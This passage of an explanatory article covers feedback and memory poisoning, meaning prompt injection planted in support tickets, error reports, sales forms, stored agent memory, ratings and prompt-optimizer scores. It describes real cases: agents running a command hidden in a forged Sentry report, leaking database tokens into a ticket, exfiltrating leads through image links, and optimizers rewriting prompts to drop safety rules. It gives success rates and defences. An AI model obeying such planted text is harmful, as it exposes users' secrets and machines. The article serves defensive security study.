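# Feedback poisoning: prompt injection through feedback and memory that a model later reads

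## What feedback poisoning is

Feedback poisoning is an attack on software that relies on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An attacker plants text, called the payload, where the software collects feedback or keeps memories. Later, a model reads the payload while working for someone else, and the payload changes what the model does. The attack is a form of prompt injection, which means getting a language model to follow instructions that the people it works for did not give.

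Two fairly recent software design practices make the attack worthwhile. Many models now work as agents, which proceed in steps and can call tools, for instance to read mail or run code. Many agents also have a long-term memory, text that they save in one session and can read in later ones. So a model can read a stranger's words long after they were written, and have the tools to act on them.

Suppose a shop has an AI agent that reads new customer comments each morning and saves notes on them. Weeks later, a staff member asks which supplier should get the next glassware order, and the agent uses its notes to give advice. One of the comments looked like an ordinary review, but its author wrote it to get the agent to favor a particular supplier. If that message ended up in the notes, the shop may order from the wrong supplier even though nobody broke into its systems.

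### How a model gets its text

A language model by itself carries nothing over from one call to the next. Apart from what training put into its weights (the numbers that make up the model), everything it can use has to be in its context. In Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* the word covers all the tokens, meaning words and pieces of words, that the model has before it when it produces output. The program around the model puts this material together afresh at each step. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, write the procedure as

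C = A(I, H, p, q)

where C is the context and A the method of assembly. I stands for the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. H is the history of the present session, including whatever the tools have returned, and q is the user's current request. The remaining term, p, is the portion of the system's stored material that the program brings in for this step.

The store behind p is usually much larger than p, and stored text affects the model only if it is loaded into p. Some of it is loaded automatically. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads files named CLAUDE.md at the start and looks up other files as it needs them. The shop's assistant might handle its notes in either way, and the choice greatly affects how likely the comment's author is to influence the model.

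All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers divide the sequence with role tags, which mark text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. The model is meant to use a tool's output as information but never follow instructions in it. However, models don't reliably go by these tags. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which tag a passage carried. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect. They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. If models went by the tags, the classifier should have identified these messages as tool output, but across four open models it gave "user" a probability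 of 76 to 88% and "tool" never more than 20%.

Attacks succeed more often when that confusion is greater. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues found that the injections that registered as least user-like succeeded 2% of the time, and the most user-like 70%. They tested models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work, but larger models share the same underlying design. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a model only predicts the next token, and nothing in that process enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Training can make a model less likely to obey a command in a customer's comment, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't.

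### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types to the model, and early work assumed that it would happen this way. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves instructions in material that the victim's assistant is likely to fetch, without interacting with the assistant directly. The researchers tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the web page that a user had open. They were able to steer it with instructions in a part of the page that browsers do not display. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate.

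The 2023 paper also contains an early case of memory poisoning, though not under that name. Greshake and colleagues gave a chat application running on GPT-4 a small store as memory. In the first session, an injection led the model to save part of the attack there. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, when the injection took effect again. The payload only made the model talk like a pirate. The demonstration used a mock-up and relied on the user asking for the poisoned entry, but it had all the components of the later attacks.

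Feedback poisoning is indirect prompt injection whose text is stored in feedback or memory until a model reads it. Xie and colleagues classify injections separately by whether the text arrives directly or indirectly and by whether its influence outlasts the session. Most feedback poisoning is both indirect and lasting, but it doesn't have to be lasting. If the planted comment misleads the shop's assistant only on the morning the assistant reads it, and leaves no trace in the notes, that is still feedback poisoning, because the shop's website had stored the comment first. When the text, or something derived from it, enters the agent's own long-term memory, the attack is called memory poisoning.

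### From submission to action

Every attack of this sort has to get through four stages. The attacker submits text, a system stores it, a later step retrieves it, and the model acts on it. In the shop example, the attacker posts the comment. The website stores it, and the assistant stores the text again in its notes. When someone later asks about suppliers, the relevant note is retrieved into the context, and the assistant acts on it when advising staff.

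The stored text need not use the attacker's wording. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the memory store ends up with the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase that means the same. A note saying that customers are pleased with a certain supplier would be enough. According to *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, the memory's design directly affects whether a payload survives being written to memory, reappears in a later context and produces the behaviour the attacker wanted.

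Three measurements follow from the stages. The write rate is the share of attempts after which the payload or its meaning is in memory. The retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which it enters the context, and the later-action rate is the share of later sessions in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Xie and colleagues measured all three on 486 test cases set in online retail, travel and finance. They used five models to run an agent with memory, files and tools. The agent first received the malicious request. The researchers then closed the session, kept only what the agent had stored, and opened a new session with an innocent request.

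On average, the payload got into storage in 77.4% of attempts. It came back into the context in 86.3% of the cases where it had been written, and the agent acted on it in 64.6% of the cases where it had come back. The full attack succeeded in 41.9% of attempts. (The three rates multiply to slightly more than that because the figures are averages over models and settings.) The write rate would probably be lower for the shop's attacker. Here the malicious text arrived as a request to the agent, whereas the shop's attacker has one comment in a morning's batch and nobody asking the assistant to save it.

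An attack can have similar end-to-end success rates on two models but fail at different stages, so those rates alone don't show a defender which stage to work on. In the retail setting, GLM-5.1 stored the payload in only 37% of attempts but acted on it every time it came back into context. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, stored it 96.3% of the time but acted on it in 39.6% of the cases where it came back. The end-to-end rates were 34.6% for GLM-5.1 and 28.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Most failures to write were refusals, and most failures to retrieve happened because the agent never searched its memory.

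The attacker's aim mattered more than the setting. Payloads that altered a fact succeeded in 73.6% of attempts, those that altered an action in 35.5%, and those that tried to change which option the agent preferred in only 6.8%. In just over half the cases where the payload reached the context but failed, the agent had kept to its existing criteria. An assistant that would ignore an order to prefer one of the shop's suppliers may well accept a false report that the supplier's deliveries have become faster, and then recommend that supplier for sensible reasons.

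### The likeness to stored cross-site scripting

Xie and colleagues modelled their account on an older problem in web security, stored cross-site scripting. MITRE's *CWE-79*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the attack. An attacker submits text containing a script to a website, say in a forum post, and the site saves it in a database. Later the site includes the saved text in a page, and the visitor's browser runs the script with the site's authority because the page came from the site. The best targets for an attacker are pages seen by many people or by a privileged person. One of MITRE's examples is a script in a log message that runs when an administrator opens the log.

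In both attacks, the submission is harmless when it arrives, the damage comes later in someone else's session, and the attacker does not need to be present. The administrator reading the log plays the same role as an agent with access to the shop's orders. The text is also trusted more when it comes from the system's own storage than it was as a stranger's comment.

The fix for cross-site scripting does not carry over to feedback poisoning. Browsers run scripts because of particular characters in the page, so a site can convert those characters into a form that the browser displays but does not run. MITRE rates this output encoding as the most effective fix, and it works even when a site forgets to check one of its input fields. A payload for a language model may be a plain English sentence, with no special characters to convert. It can also survive being reworded in a summary, which would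 destroy a script. David C draws the same contrast with SQL injection, an attack on databases. Developers can pass user input to a database separately, so that the database never treats it as a command. A model's context has no such separation, and he thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed. He advises assuming that the model can be misled and limiting the consequences.

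Feedback poisoning is less reliable for the attacker than a malicious script in a web page, because a browser runs the script whenever it loads it, while a model may read a payload and carry on with its job.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The usual attacker in this research has few powers. Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who can put text into web pages, documents, emails or other material that the agent will normally process. The attacker cannot read or edit the memory store, change the system prompt or send messages as the user, and does not know which model is running. Any customer of the shop fits this description. Xie and colleagues also let the attacker talk to the agent as a user, but they likewise rule out direct access to the agent's memory and any power to force its retrieval. In the shop example, the attacker writes the comment without knowing what staff will ask.

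Some well-known results assume an attacker with more access than this. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the access they require. At one end, AgentPoison (2024) succeeds at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the stored material poisoned, but its attacker can write directly to the store. MINJA needs only ordinary queries, but its attacker must be a user of the agent. At the other end, eTAMP needs only a web page that the agent visits. Lin and colleagues warn against comparing success rates across these groups. The highest rates often come from the attackers with the most access.

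Knowledge can also count as an advantage. The attacker in *MemoryDojo* has a description of the target's memory system and uses a second language model to revise the payload over several rounds of practice on a stand-in. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that rewrite prompts in response to scores, and in some of its tests the attacker controls those scores. Dash and colleagues do not consider memory shared by several users, where a malicious user could reach the others without planting anything outside.

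### Ratings that train a model

Researchers also use the phrase "feedback poisoning" for a different attack, on the ratings that companies use to train their models. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed how one ordinary user might do this with only prompts and the upvote and downvote buttons. Because the user can rate the model's replies but not write them, they ask the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvote the reply whenever it picks the false one. The choice is random because if the model never produced the false statement, the user would have nothing to upvote, and if it always did, training would have little left to reinforce.

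The researchers simulated this with a model of 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 2,000 rated replies, a tenth of them poisoned, and some of the poisoned ones claimed that an invented animal called a wag exists. Before training, the model chose the false claims about such inventions in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it chose them in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added the target question to the prompt. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The effect was much weaker on open questions. With this training set, the model went back to its old answers about the invented animal, and even 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced the poisoned answer only 16% of the time. The model picked up insecure programming habits more easily, and they appeared in 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks.

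That attack changes the model's weights. It takes effect after the company's next round of training, and then reaches everyone who uses the new model, whatever text they give it. The planted comment in the shop leaves the weights unchanged. It affects only an assistant that has the comment, or a note derived from it, in its context, but it can do so the next morning. If staff find and delete the comment and every note that came from it, the same model will give its advice as though the comment had never existed. Hillel and colleagues' poisoned model would still treat wags as real even if someone deleted all the ratings.

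## Tickets, forms and error reports that an agent reads

In the simplest form of feedback poisoning, an outsider puts the payload in a support ticket, enquiry form or error report, which a company's software saves and an employee's agent later opens during ordinary work. This attack doesn't use the agent's memory. The software normally saves the text word for word, so the attacker doesn't need to get a model to write the payload down, the step at which more than a fifth of attempts failed in Xie and colleagues' tests. The payload stays in the database until somebody asks the agent about that record.

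Agents reach such records through connectors, which are programs that pass an agent's requests to another service and return the results. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic. If a programmer connects an agent to the company's error tracker and asks it to look into last night's crashes, the agent will fetch the reports itself. Any text an outsider wrote in those reports then enters the agent's context as tool output.

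### Agentjacking

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack on programmers who use Sentry, a popular service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Tenet, which specialises in security for AI agents, calls the attack agentjacking.

The attack starts with a key that anyone can find in the JavaScript code of a website that uses Sentry. When a page crashes, the visitor's browser uses this key, which Sentry calls a DSN (Data Source Name), to send Sentry a report. The key allows its holder to send reports but not to read any, so Sentry documents it as safe to publish. But an attacker who copies the key can report a crash that never happened, and Sentry will file the report with the real ones.

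The attacker then makes part of the report look like Sentry's own work. According to The Hacker News, Tenet put Markdown, a simple notation for headings and code blocks, into the error message and the names of some data fields. When Sentry's connector passed the report to an agent, this text looked the same as the sections Sentry's template produces. One fake section, headed "Resolution", contained a command.

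The planted error report has no effect until a developer asks an agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. The agent then fetches the open errors, finds one that seems to include a solution, and runs the command it contains. In the demonstration that Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes, the command downloaded a test package that Tenet had placed on npm, the public registry of JavaScript code, and ran it on the developer's machine with the developer's rights. Sentry's connector cannot run commands, so the attack also depended on the agent's own access to the command line. A malicious package could have collected the passwords and keys on the developer's machine, including those for cloud services and private code.

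Tenet reports that the attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud pipelines. Agents at more than 100 organisations ran the test package, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. The Hacker News reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests but does not give the number of attempts or a breakdown by agent, so the figure is of little use for comparing the three products. Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations whose public keys accepted injected reports. Only some of these will have an agent connected to Sentry and allowed to run commands, so the number an attacker could exploit is probably much smaller.

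The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran the code even when told to ignore untrusted data, although it does not say how often. The instruction probably failed because the attacker had made the text look like Sentry's, so the agents did not recognise it as untrusted. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models often judge where text comes from by how it reads and pay little attention to its tag.

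Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible". This is partly fair, because Sentry exists to take reports from strangers' browsers and has no sure way to tell an invented crash from a real one. Sentry added a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's demonstration, but an attacker could use different words.

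Tenet argues that no existing security product would detect the attack, because every action in it is authorised. The developer is allowed to use the agent, and the agent is allowed to read Sentry and run commands. This is a fair criticism of products that look for unauthorised access, but not of every control. A company can still limit which commands the agent runs and which keys it can access.

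An attack through a stored record can do damage beyond a single command and turn into memory poisoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* covers later work in which Tenet used companies' own agents to reroute the companies' email and web traffic around the firewall. The attack could also leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, tools and memory.

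### A support ticket and a sales form

Agentjacking gets an agent to run a program. Two demonstrations from 2025 used only the access to data that the agents already had.

In July 2025 the security company General Analysis showed how an attacker could use a support ticket to extract private data from a database hosted on Supabase. Simon Willison (2025) summarises the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reads the database through Supabase's connector, using an administrative role that bypasses row-level security, the feature that limits which rows each user can see. One of the tickets contains instructions for the assistant to read a table of secret access tokens.

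The tokens were then leaked through the ticket itself. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) recounts that the payload told the assistant to write the private data into a text field the attacker could see. The attacker could then read the data by looking at the ticket again, without needing a server to receive it. A single connector gave the assistant access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls a "lethal trifecta".

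Supabase offers a read-only mode for its connector, which runs the agent's queries as a database user who cannot change anything and switches off the other tools that make changes. Developers can also choose which groups of tools the agent gets. Read-only mode would have stopped the assistant from writing the tokens into the ticket but not from reading them, and an assistant that can also open web pages or send email could pass them on that way.

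The security company Noma discovered ForcedLeak, a vulnerability in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Companies use Salesforce to keep records of customers and sales leads, or possible customers. They can put Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form on their websites, and each submission becomes a lead record. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that the attacker hid commands in the form's Description field, which holds about 42,000 characters. The commands took effect when an employee asked Agentforce about that lead.

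Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, describes a payload designed to send out data through the web address of an image. The payload was a numbered list of requests, including a harmless one about mixing colours. One item asked for the email addresses of the company's sales leads, and the last asked the agent to end its answer with a picture whose web address contained those email addresses. A browser has to request a picture to display it, and that request would have sent the email addresses to whoever ran the server. Salesforce restricted the websites from which its pages could load images, but it still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, so an attacker could have bought it.

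Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. It scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity and affected any organisation that used Agentforce with the web form switched on, according to The Hacker News (2025). Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had taken back the expired domain and begun enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output. These measures block the route Noma found for sending data out. They don't stop the agent from obeying text in a form, so a payload designed to give the employee a false answer might still work. Salesforce also advised customers to check their existing leads for unusual submissions, because a patch does not remove payloads already in the records.

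### Why strangers' records carry so much weight

In each case the company had good reason to let strangers write to its systems. A browser has to be able to report a crash without logging in, and a sales form has to accept people the company doesn't know yet. Companies can check submissions more carefully, but if they closed these channels they would lose the crash reports and sales inquiries.

The attacks did harm because the agent reading the text had more access than the person who wrote it. A customer who wrote a support ticket could not see other customers' data, and the holder of a Sentry key could not run code on anyone's machine. Those restrictions held throughout the attacks. The attackers got around them by writing text for agents that had an administrator's access to the database, a salesperson's access to the leads or a developer's access to the command line. Employees have had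 the same access for decades, but few would paste the company's access tokens into a ticket because a customer's message told them to.

The format of these records also encourages the reader to act on them. Developers and their agents expect an error report to help them fix the error, so a section called "Resolution" seems to belong there. A support ticket normally contains a request that the reader is often responsible for carrying out. The agent can't disregard everything outsiders write, because its task is to deal with it. It has to decide which parts to rely on, and an attacker who can imitate the format can influence that decision.

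### Forged data instead of orders

The fake report in agentjacking told the agent to run a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which the planted text forges information that the agent trusts, such as the sender of a message or the result of an earlier step, and doesn't need to give the agent an order.

Tools can return both trusted and untrusted data. In an email, the sender's address is trusted because the mail service fills it in, while the body is untrusted because the sender can write anything there. The model receives both in one piece of text, where punctuation such as quotation marks and braces shows where each field begins and ends. An attacker can write text in the body that looks like the end of one email and the start of another from a different sender. The mail program still treats this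 as one message, but the model may read it as two and believe that the second came from, say, the user's manager.

The paper compares this with an ordinary injected command in two formulas, which in slightly simplified notation are

Injected command: M(I, (T, U + a)) ≈ M(I + a, (T, U))

Forged data: M(I, (T, U + a)) ≈ M(I, (T + a, U))

M is the model, I is its instructions (which here include the system prompt and the user's request), T is the trusted data, U is the untrusted data, and a is the attacker's text. The left side is the same in both lines because the attacker can add text only to the untrusted data. If an injected command works, the model produces nearly the same output as if the text had been among its instructions. If forged data works, the output is nearly the same as if the text had come from the tool, and the agent continues the user's task using false information.

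Escaping (converting) special characters stops cross-site scripting but is much less reliable against forged data. A conventional program follows exact rules about where a field ends, but a language model judges from the whole text, so a forgery only has to resemble the real format closely enough. When Choi and colleagues put escaped quotation marks into records for GPT-5.2, the attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. With dollar signs instead, which no real program would accept, it still succeeded 38.8% of the time. Agents might therefore still mistake an attacker's section for one of Sentry's even if Sentry escaped the Markdown in its error reports.

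#### Attacks on existing products

Agents that browse the web often work from a summary of the page in which every button and piece of text has a number. In one of the attacks, the researchers wrote a product review containing text that looked like another line of the summary, for a "Read More" button with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. They then asked the agent to summarise the reviews. The agent tried to click "Read More" to see more reviews, but the browser used the number and clicked "Buy Now". The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that the author of a review can't predict.

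Claude in Chrome first asked the user for permission to click on the website, but didn't say which button it would click. Approval was also a weak safeguard in the attacks on coding agents. In one, a developer asked the agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended in an online discussion. The attacker had posted a comment containing a second, forged comment under a maintainer's name, with a command that installed a malicious package. The forged comment deceived Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Claude Code asked the developer to approve the command, but described it as the maintainer's suggestion.

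The same three agents also approved malicious code without reading it. When an outsider proposes a change to a project, a developer may ask an agent to review it and accept it if it looks good. The researchers put a forged record in the description of such a change, so that the agent seemed to have already fetched the code and found a harmless edit. The agents relied on this record and accepted the malicious change. The researchers could imitate the markers around a tool's results only after getting the models to reveal them, and an attacker may not always be able to do that. An attacker can learn the formats of comments and web pages much more easily, by running the same agent and inspecting them.

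These tests show that the attacks can work on real products, but they don't give a success rate for each one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

#### Success rates and filters

Choi and colleagues tested the basic technique on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 157 test cases that included emails, calendar entries, discussion comments and web pages. The models had to answer simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment, and an attack succeeded if the model returned the forged value. On records in JSON, a common format that puts names and values in quotation marks, success rates ranged from 31.3% for Gemini 3 Pro to 43.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. On web pages, they ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Attacks that used a few loose fields instead of a complete fake record succeeded only 11.8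 to 20% of the time. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist the attack better.

The researchers also compared forged data with injected commands in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.2 with no added defences obeyed the commands in 0.2% of 935 attacks, but 49.1% of the 108 attacks with forged data succeeded. Part of this gap may be because the commands came with the 2024 benchmark, so developers have had time to train their models against similar attacks, while the forgeries were new. The 0.2% is also little reassurance to Sentry users, because Tenet's payload contained a command and succeeded far more often. One reason may be that Tenet combined the two methods by placing its command in a forged section.

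Filters that look for commands miss forged data because it contains none. A forged email header, for example, looks much like a real one. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that scans text before the model reads it, flagged 326 of the 935 commands and none of the 108 forgeries. A filter that checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request doesn't help much either, because the agent is still doing what the user asked. The one that Choi and colleagues tested let 94 of the 108 attacks through. It sent the other 14 to a human, but identified the forged data as the problem in only one of them.

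Stripping suspicious punctuation from outsiders' text stopped most forgeries in the simple tests, but it also damaged web addresses and file names. The models' accuracy on harmless JSON records fell from over 81% to around 70%. The researchers also tried random identifiers, like those in ChatGPT Atlas. They added a random code to each field name and told the model to trust only fields with the right code. This cut the forgeries' success rate on JSON records to 3% or less, with little or no loss of accuracy for most models.

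In the AgentDojo tasks, however, the codes only reduced the rate from 49.1% to 28.7%. Most of the remaining successful attacks involved lists. If the user asked for the total of all transactions, the agent included a forged transaction in the sum even though its fields carried the wrong code. An online shop would have the same problem if it asked an agent how many customers had praised a supplier. One customer could write a review that looks like ten reviews, and the agent might count them all.

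## Scores and critiques that rewrite a prompt

A forged review can mislead the shop's agent only while the review is in its context. Some companies also use feedback to rewrite the system prompt, which applies to every user's request. If poisoned feedback changes that prompt, the attack affects people whose requests have nothing to do with the attacker's text. That text doesn't have to appear in the new prompt, because a model writes the prompt and the attack works if the feedback misleads that model.

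Programs that do this rewriting are called prompt optimizers. Developers use them because a model's performance can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded, and finding good wording by hand is slow. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can spoil a whole class of later answers, while a misleading comment on one answer may spoil only that answer.

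### One round of a prompt optimizer

Suppose the shop has a chatbot for customers and wants it to be more helpful. The optimizer takes ten questions from the shop's logs, and the chatbot answers them under its current system prompt. A scoring program, often another language model, gives each answer a numerical score. Another model then reads the questions, answers and scores, and writes a new system prompt that should lead to higher scores. The cycle repeats with the new prompt and the next ten questions, for as many rounds as the developer wants.

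TextGrad, a well-known optimizer, borrows its vocabulary from the training of neural networks. Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2026), in *CPInj*, set out its steps, which in simplified notation are

r = M(x, p)

E = M(r, e)

g = M(E, r, p)

p′ = M(p, g)

M is a language model, x the user's query, p the current prompt and r the response. E is the model's evaluation of the response, written according to the instructions e. The "textual gradient" g is advice on changing the prompt to improve the evaluation, and p′ is the new prompt. In ordinary training, a gradient is a set of numbers that shows how to adjust the model's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the gradient is prose, so text planted in the query or the evaluation can change it.

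A customer of the shop controls x and, through it, much of r. The company normally controls E, unless it buys its scores from another firm or pays people to rate the answers. The attack has the usual four stages, but the last has two parts, because the optimizer has to write a bad prompt and the chatbot then has to follow it.

### Harmful queries and false scores

Zhao and colleagues compared attacks through the queries with attacks through the scores. They took requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of requests that a safe model should refuse, and used 100 for the optimizer to learn from and 300 for testing. GPT-4.1 served as both the chatbot and the optimizer. The chatbot started with a one-line prompt telling it to be a helpful assistant, and TextGrad rewrote this prompt over 50 steps, using ten queries at each step.

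The researchers measured how often the model gave harmful answers to the test requests. If h₀ is that rate at the start and h₁ to h₅₀ are the rates after each step, their measure of damage is

Δ = max(h₁, …, h₅₀) − h₀

They used the highest rate because a developer might stop at any step. This measure is deliberately cautious because it describes the worst prompt the optimizer wrote along the way, which the developer might never use.

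| What the attacker did | What the real score measured | Rate at start | Highest rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent harmful queries | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% | −2 |
| Sent harmful queries | Helpfulness, from a different scoring model | 8% | 24% | +16 |
| Sent harmful queries | Correctness | 8% | 27% | +18 |
| Replaced the score | Harmfulness | 7% | 54% | +48 |
| Replaced the score, with the optimizer Trace | Harmfulness | 8% | 53% | +45 |
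| Typed fake scores into the queries | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% | +23 |
| Typed fake scores into the queries | Correctness | 8% | 56% | +48 |
| Typed fake scores into the queries, with 90% of the data from a mostly harmless set | Helpfulness | 8% | 18% | +10 |

(Some changes differ by a point from the rates beside them because of rounding.)

Harmful queries alone made the chatbot slightly safer. After the first batch, the optimizer wrote a prompt that prioritized safety and told the chatbot to refuse harmful requests, although the optimizer had been instructed only to improve helpfulness.

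Controlling the score had the opposite effect. The researchers gave the optimizer a measure of how harmful each answer was, while still telling it to make the chatbot more helpful. The optimizer wrote prompts that earned higher scores, and the worst of them told the chatbot to ignore its internal safety rules. Trace, an optimizer that works quite differently from TextGrad, did almost as badly. To control the score, an attacker would have to take over the scoring service or work as one of the raters. The company might not notice, because it can't tell from a number alone what was measured.

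Fake scores require much less access. The attacker types a score at the end of each query, inside tags that make it look like the system's own feedback. Queries that are likely to draw a harmful answer get a 10, and the others get a 0. The attacker can tell them apart by trying them on the public chatbot. The optimizer still received the real scores, but the forged ones led it to treat harmful answers as successes and write prompts telling the chatbot to minimise refusals. Choi and colleagues' forged emails use the same trick, but fake the sender instead of a score.

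The test with mostly harmless data is closest to the shop's situation, because most of the shop's customers are honest. But the rise of 10 points is hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues compare it with the fall of 2 points in a run where every query was harmful, which pushed the optimizer strongly toward stressing refusals. They don't report a run on the mixed data without fake scores, so some of the rise may have come from the mixture itself.

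Fake scores lowered the average helpfulness score from 0.61 to 0.57, and the researchers suggest that such a drop could serve as a warning of an attack. A company would first need to know what score to expect from clean data.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may be harder to deceive. But *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) tested several optimizers aimed at producing harmful answers and found that they made answers more dangerous across model families, with the largest average increases in open models.

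### Why the choice of score mattered

The first three rows of the table involve no false scores. The attacker sent the same kind of harmful queries in all three, and only the company's choice of score changed. The chatbot became slightly safer with the default score, but with the other two, the highest rate of harmful answers was about three times the starting rate.

Zhao and colleagues think the default scoring model mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, so a polite refusal of a dangerous request can still score well. A correctness score rewards refusals less, and combining it with fake scores produced a worse prompt than direct control of the scoring did. A company could therefore make itself easier to attack by choosing a measure that looks cleaner. If the shop scored its chatbot only on whether customers got what they asked for, anyone could send it hundreds of requests for undeserved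 refunds, and the optimizer might rewrite the prompt so that the chatbot grants more of them.

Optimizers can exploit a weak score even without an attacker. Wahi cites a production system in which rewriting the prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge model accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had picked up vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision at identifying defects had not improved. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led an optimizer to remove correct compliance rules from a prompt. An attacker who could corrupt the labels might get rules removed the same way, and the resulting prompt would contain no suspicious text for a reviewer to find.

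### Marking where each query ends

Zhao and colleagues defend against fake scores by putting each query between tags that mark where it begins and ends, so the optimizer can identify a fake score as part of the customer's text. This cut the rise in harmful answers from 23 points to 7, and the highest rate from 30% to 15%. The average helpfulness score returned to 0.61, and the only drawback was a few extra tokens.

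The tags can't help when the score itself is corrupt. They mark the customer's text, but a corrupted score appears outside them, where a score belongs, so nothing marks it as wrong. The researchers suggest using several independent scores and investigating cases where the scores differ widely, but did not test this.

An attacker who knows about the tags could also type a closing tag before the fake score, making the score seem to come after the query. The published tests don't cover this attack. Choi and colleagues' random codes might make it harder, but an optimizer looking for patterns across a batch might still count the forged scores, as their agents did with forged list items.

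### Newer optimizers read and write more text

The optimizer GEPA learns from written feedback and from records of what an agent did at each step. Unlike a score, these show why an answer failed, but they also give an attacker more places to put text. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes using GEPA to write a defence against memory poisoning. Whenever an attack got past the current version, the model rewriting the defence received a report that included the payload and what the agent had saved. That was a controlled experiment, but a company that lets an optimizer learn from real attacks would be feeding it text written by attackers.

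Details from individual cases can also end up in the finished prompt. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested GEPA with GPT-5.5 on command-line agent tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first phase and 195 after the second. Much of the new text was lessons named after particular tasks, and some seemed to be copied details that would be useless elsewhere. There was no attacker here either, but a false "lesson" from a poisoned case could get into the prompt in the same way.

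A company can at least read the prompt, compare it with the previous version and go back if something looks wrong, none of which is easy with a model's weights. But reading 195 lines after every update is tedious, and Wahi warns that a single added line can change a model's behaviour substantially while a long addition may do very little. Some agents update their own prompts without anyone approving each change. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that an injection that would otherwise have ended with the session can then last through later updates.

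### Prompts that several organisations write together

Organisations that cannot share their data can still optimise a prompt together. Each one improves the prompt on its own data and sends its version to a central server. A model there merges the versions, and the server returns the merged prompt for the next round. Liao and colleagues tested this setup with one malicious participant out of three. The attacker submits a whole prompt, intended to make the merged version cause subtle reasoning errors in the models that use it.

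The payload has to survive the merging and then rewriting by the honest participants. The attacker therefore used TextGrad to improve it, with a model criticising each draft on six points, including whether it caused errors, took priority over other instructions and looked like a normal prompt. Priority was especially important. In tests with GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, accuracy was 75% when all six points counted equally, 29% when causing errors counted most, and 14% when the two points about overriding other instructions counted most.

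The damage to larger models varied widely. On the medical questions, accuracy fell from 71% to 51% for GPT-4o, from 72% to 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 81% to 18% for Qwen3-32B. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o lost only 3 points. The attack lowered accuracy on the medical questions even when only about one participant in fifteen was malicious.

Detectors that checked each submission before merging protected models inconsistently. The best of the four restored Gemini's accuracy on the medical questions to only 43%. On the mathematics problems, the attack cut Gemini's accuracy from 82% to 44%, and one detector lowered it further, to 27%. The researchers' defence rewrites the merged prompt in several steps, checking it against the original task description and removing aims that don't belong there. On the medical questions, this restored GPT-4o to 72% and Qwen to 76%,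 but Gemini only to 47%. The defence needs a trustworthy task description, which the shop would have if it kept the prompt its staff originally wrote.

### Critiques that make an agent change its answer

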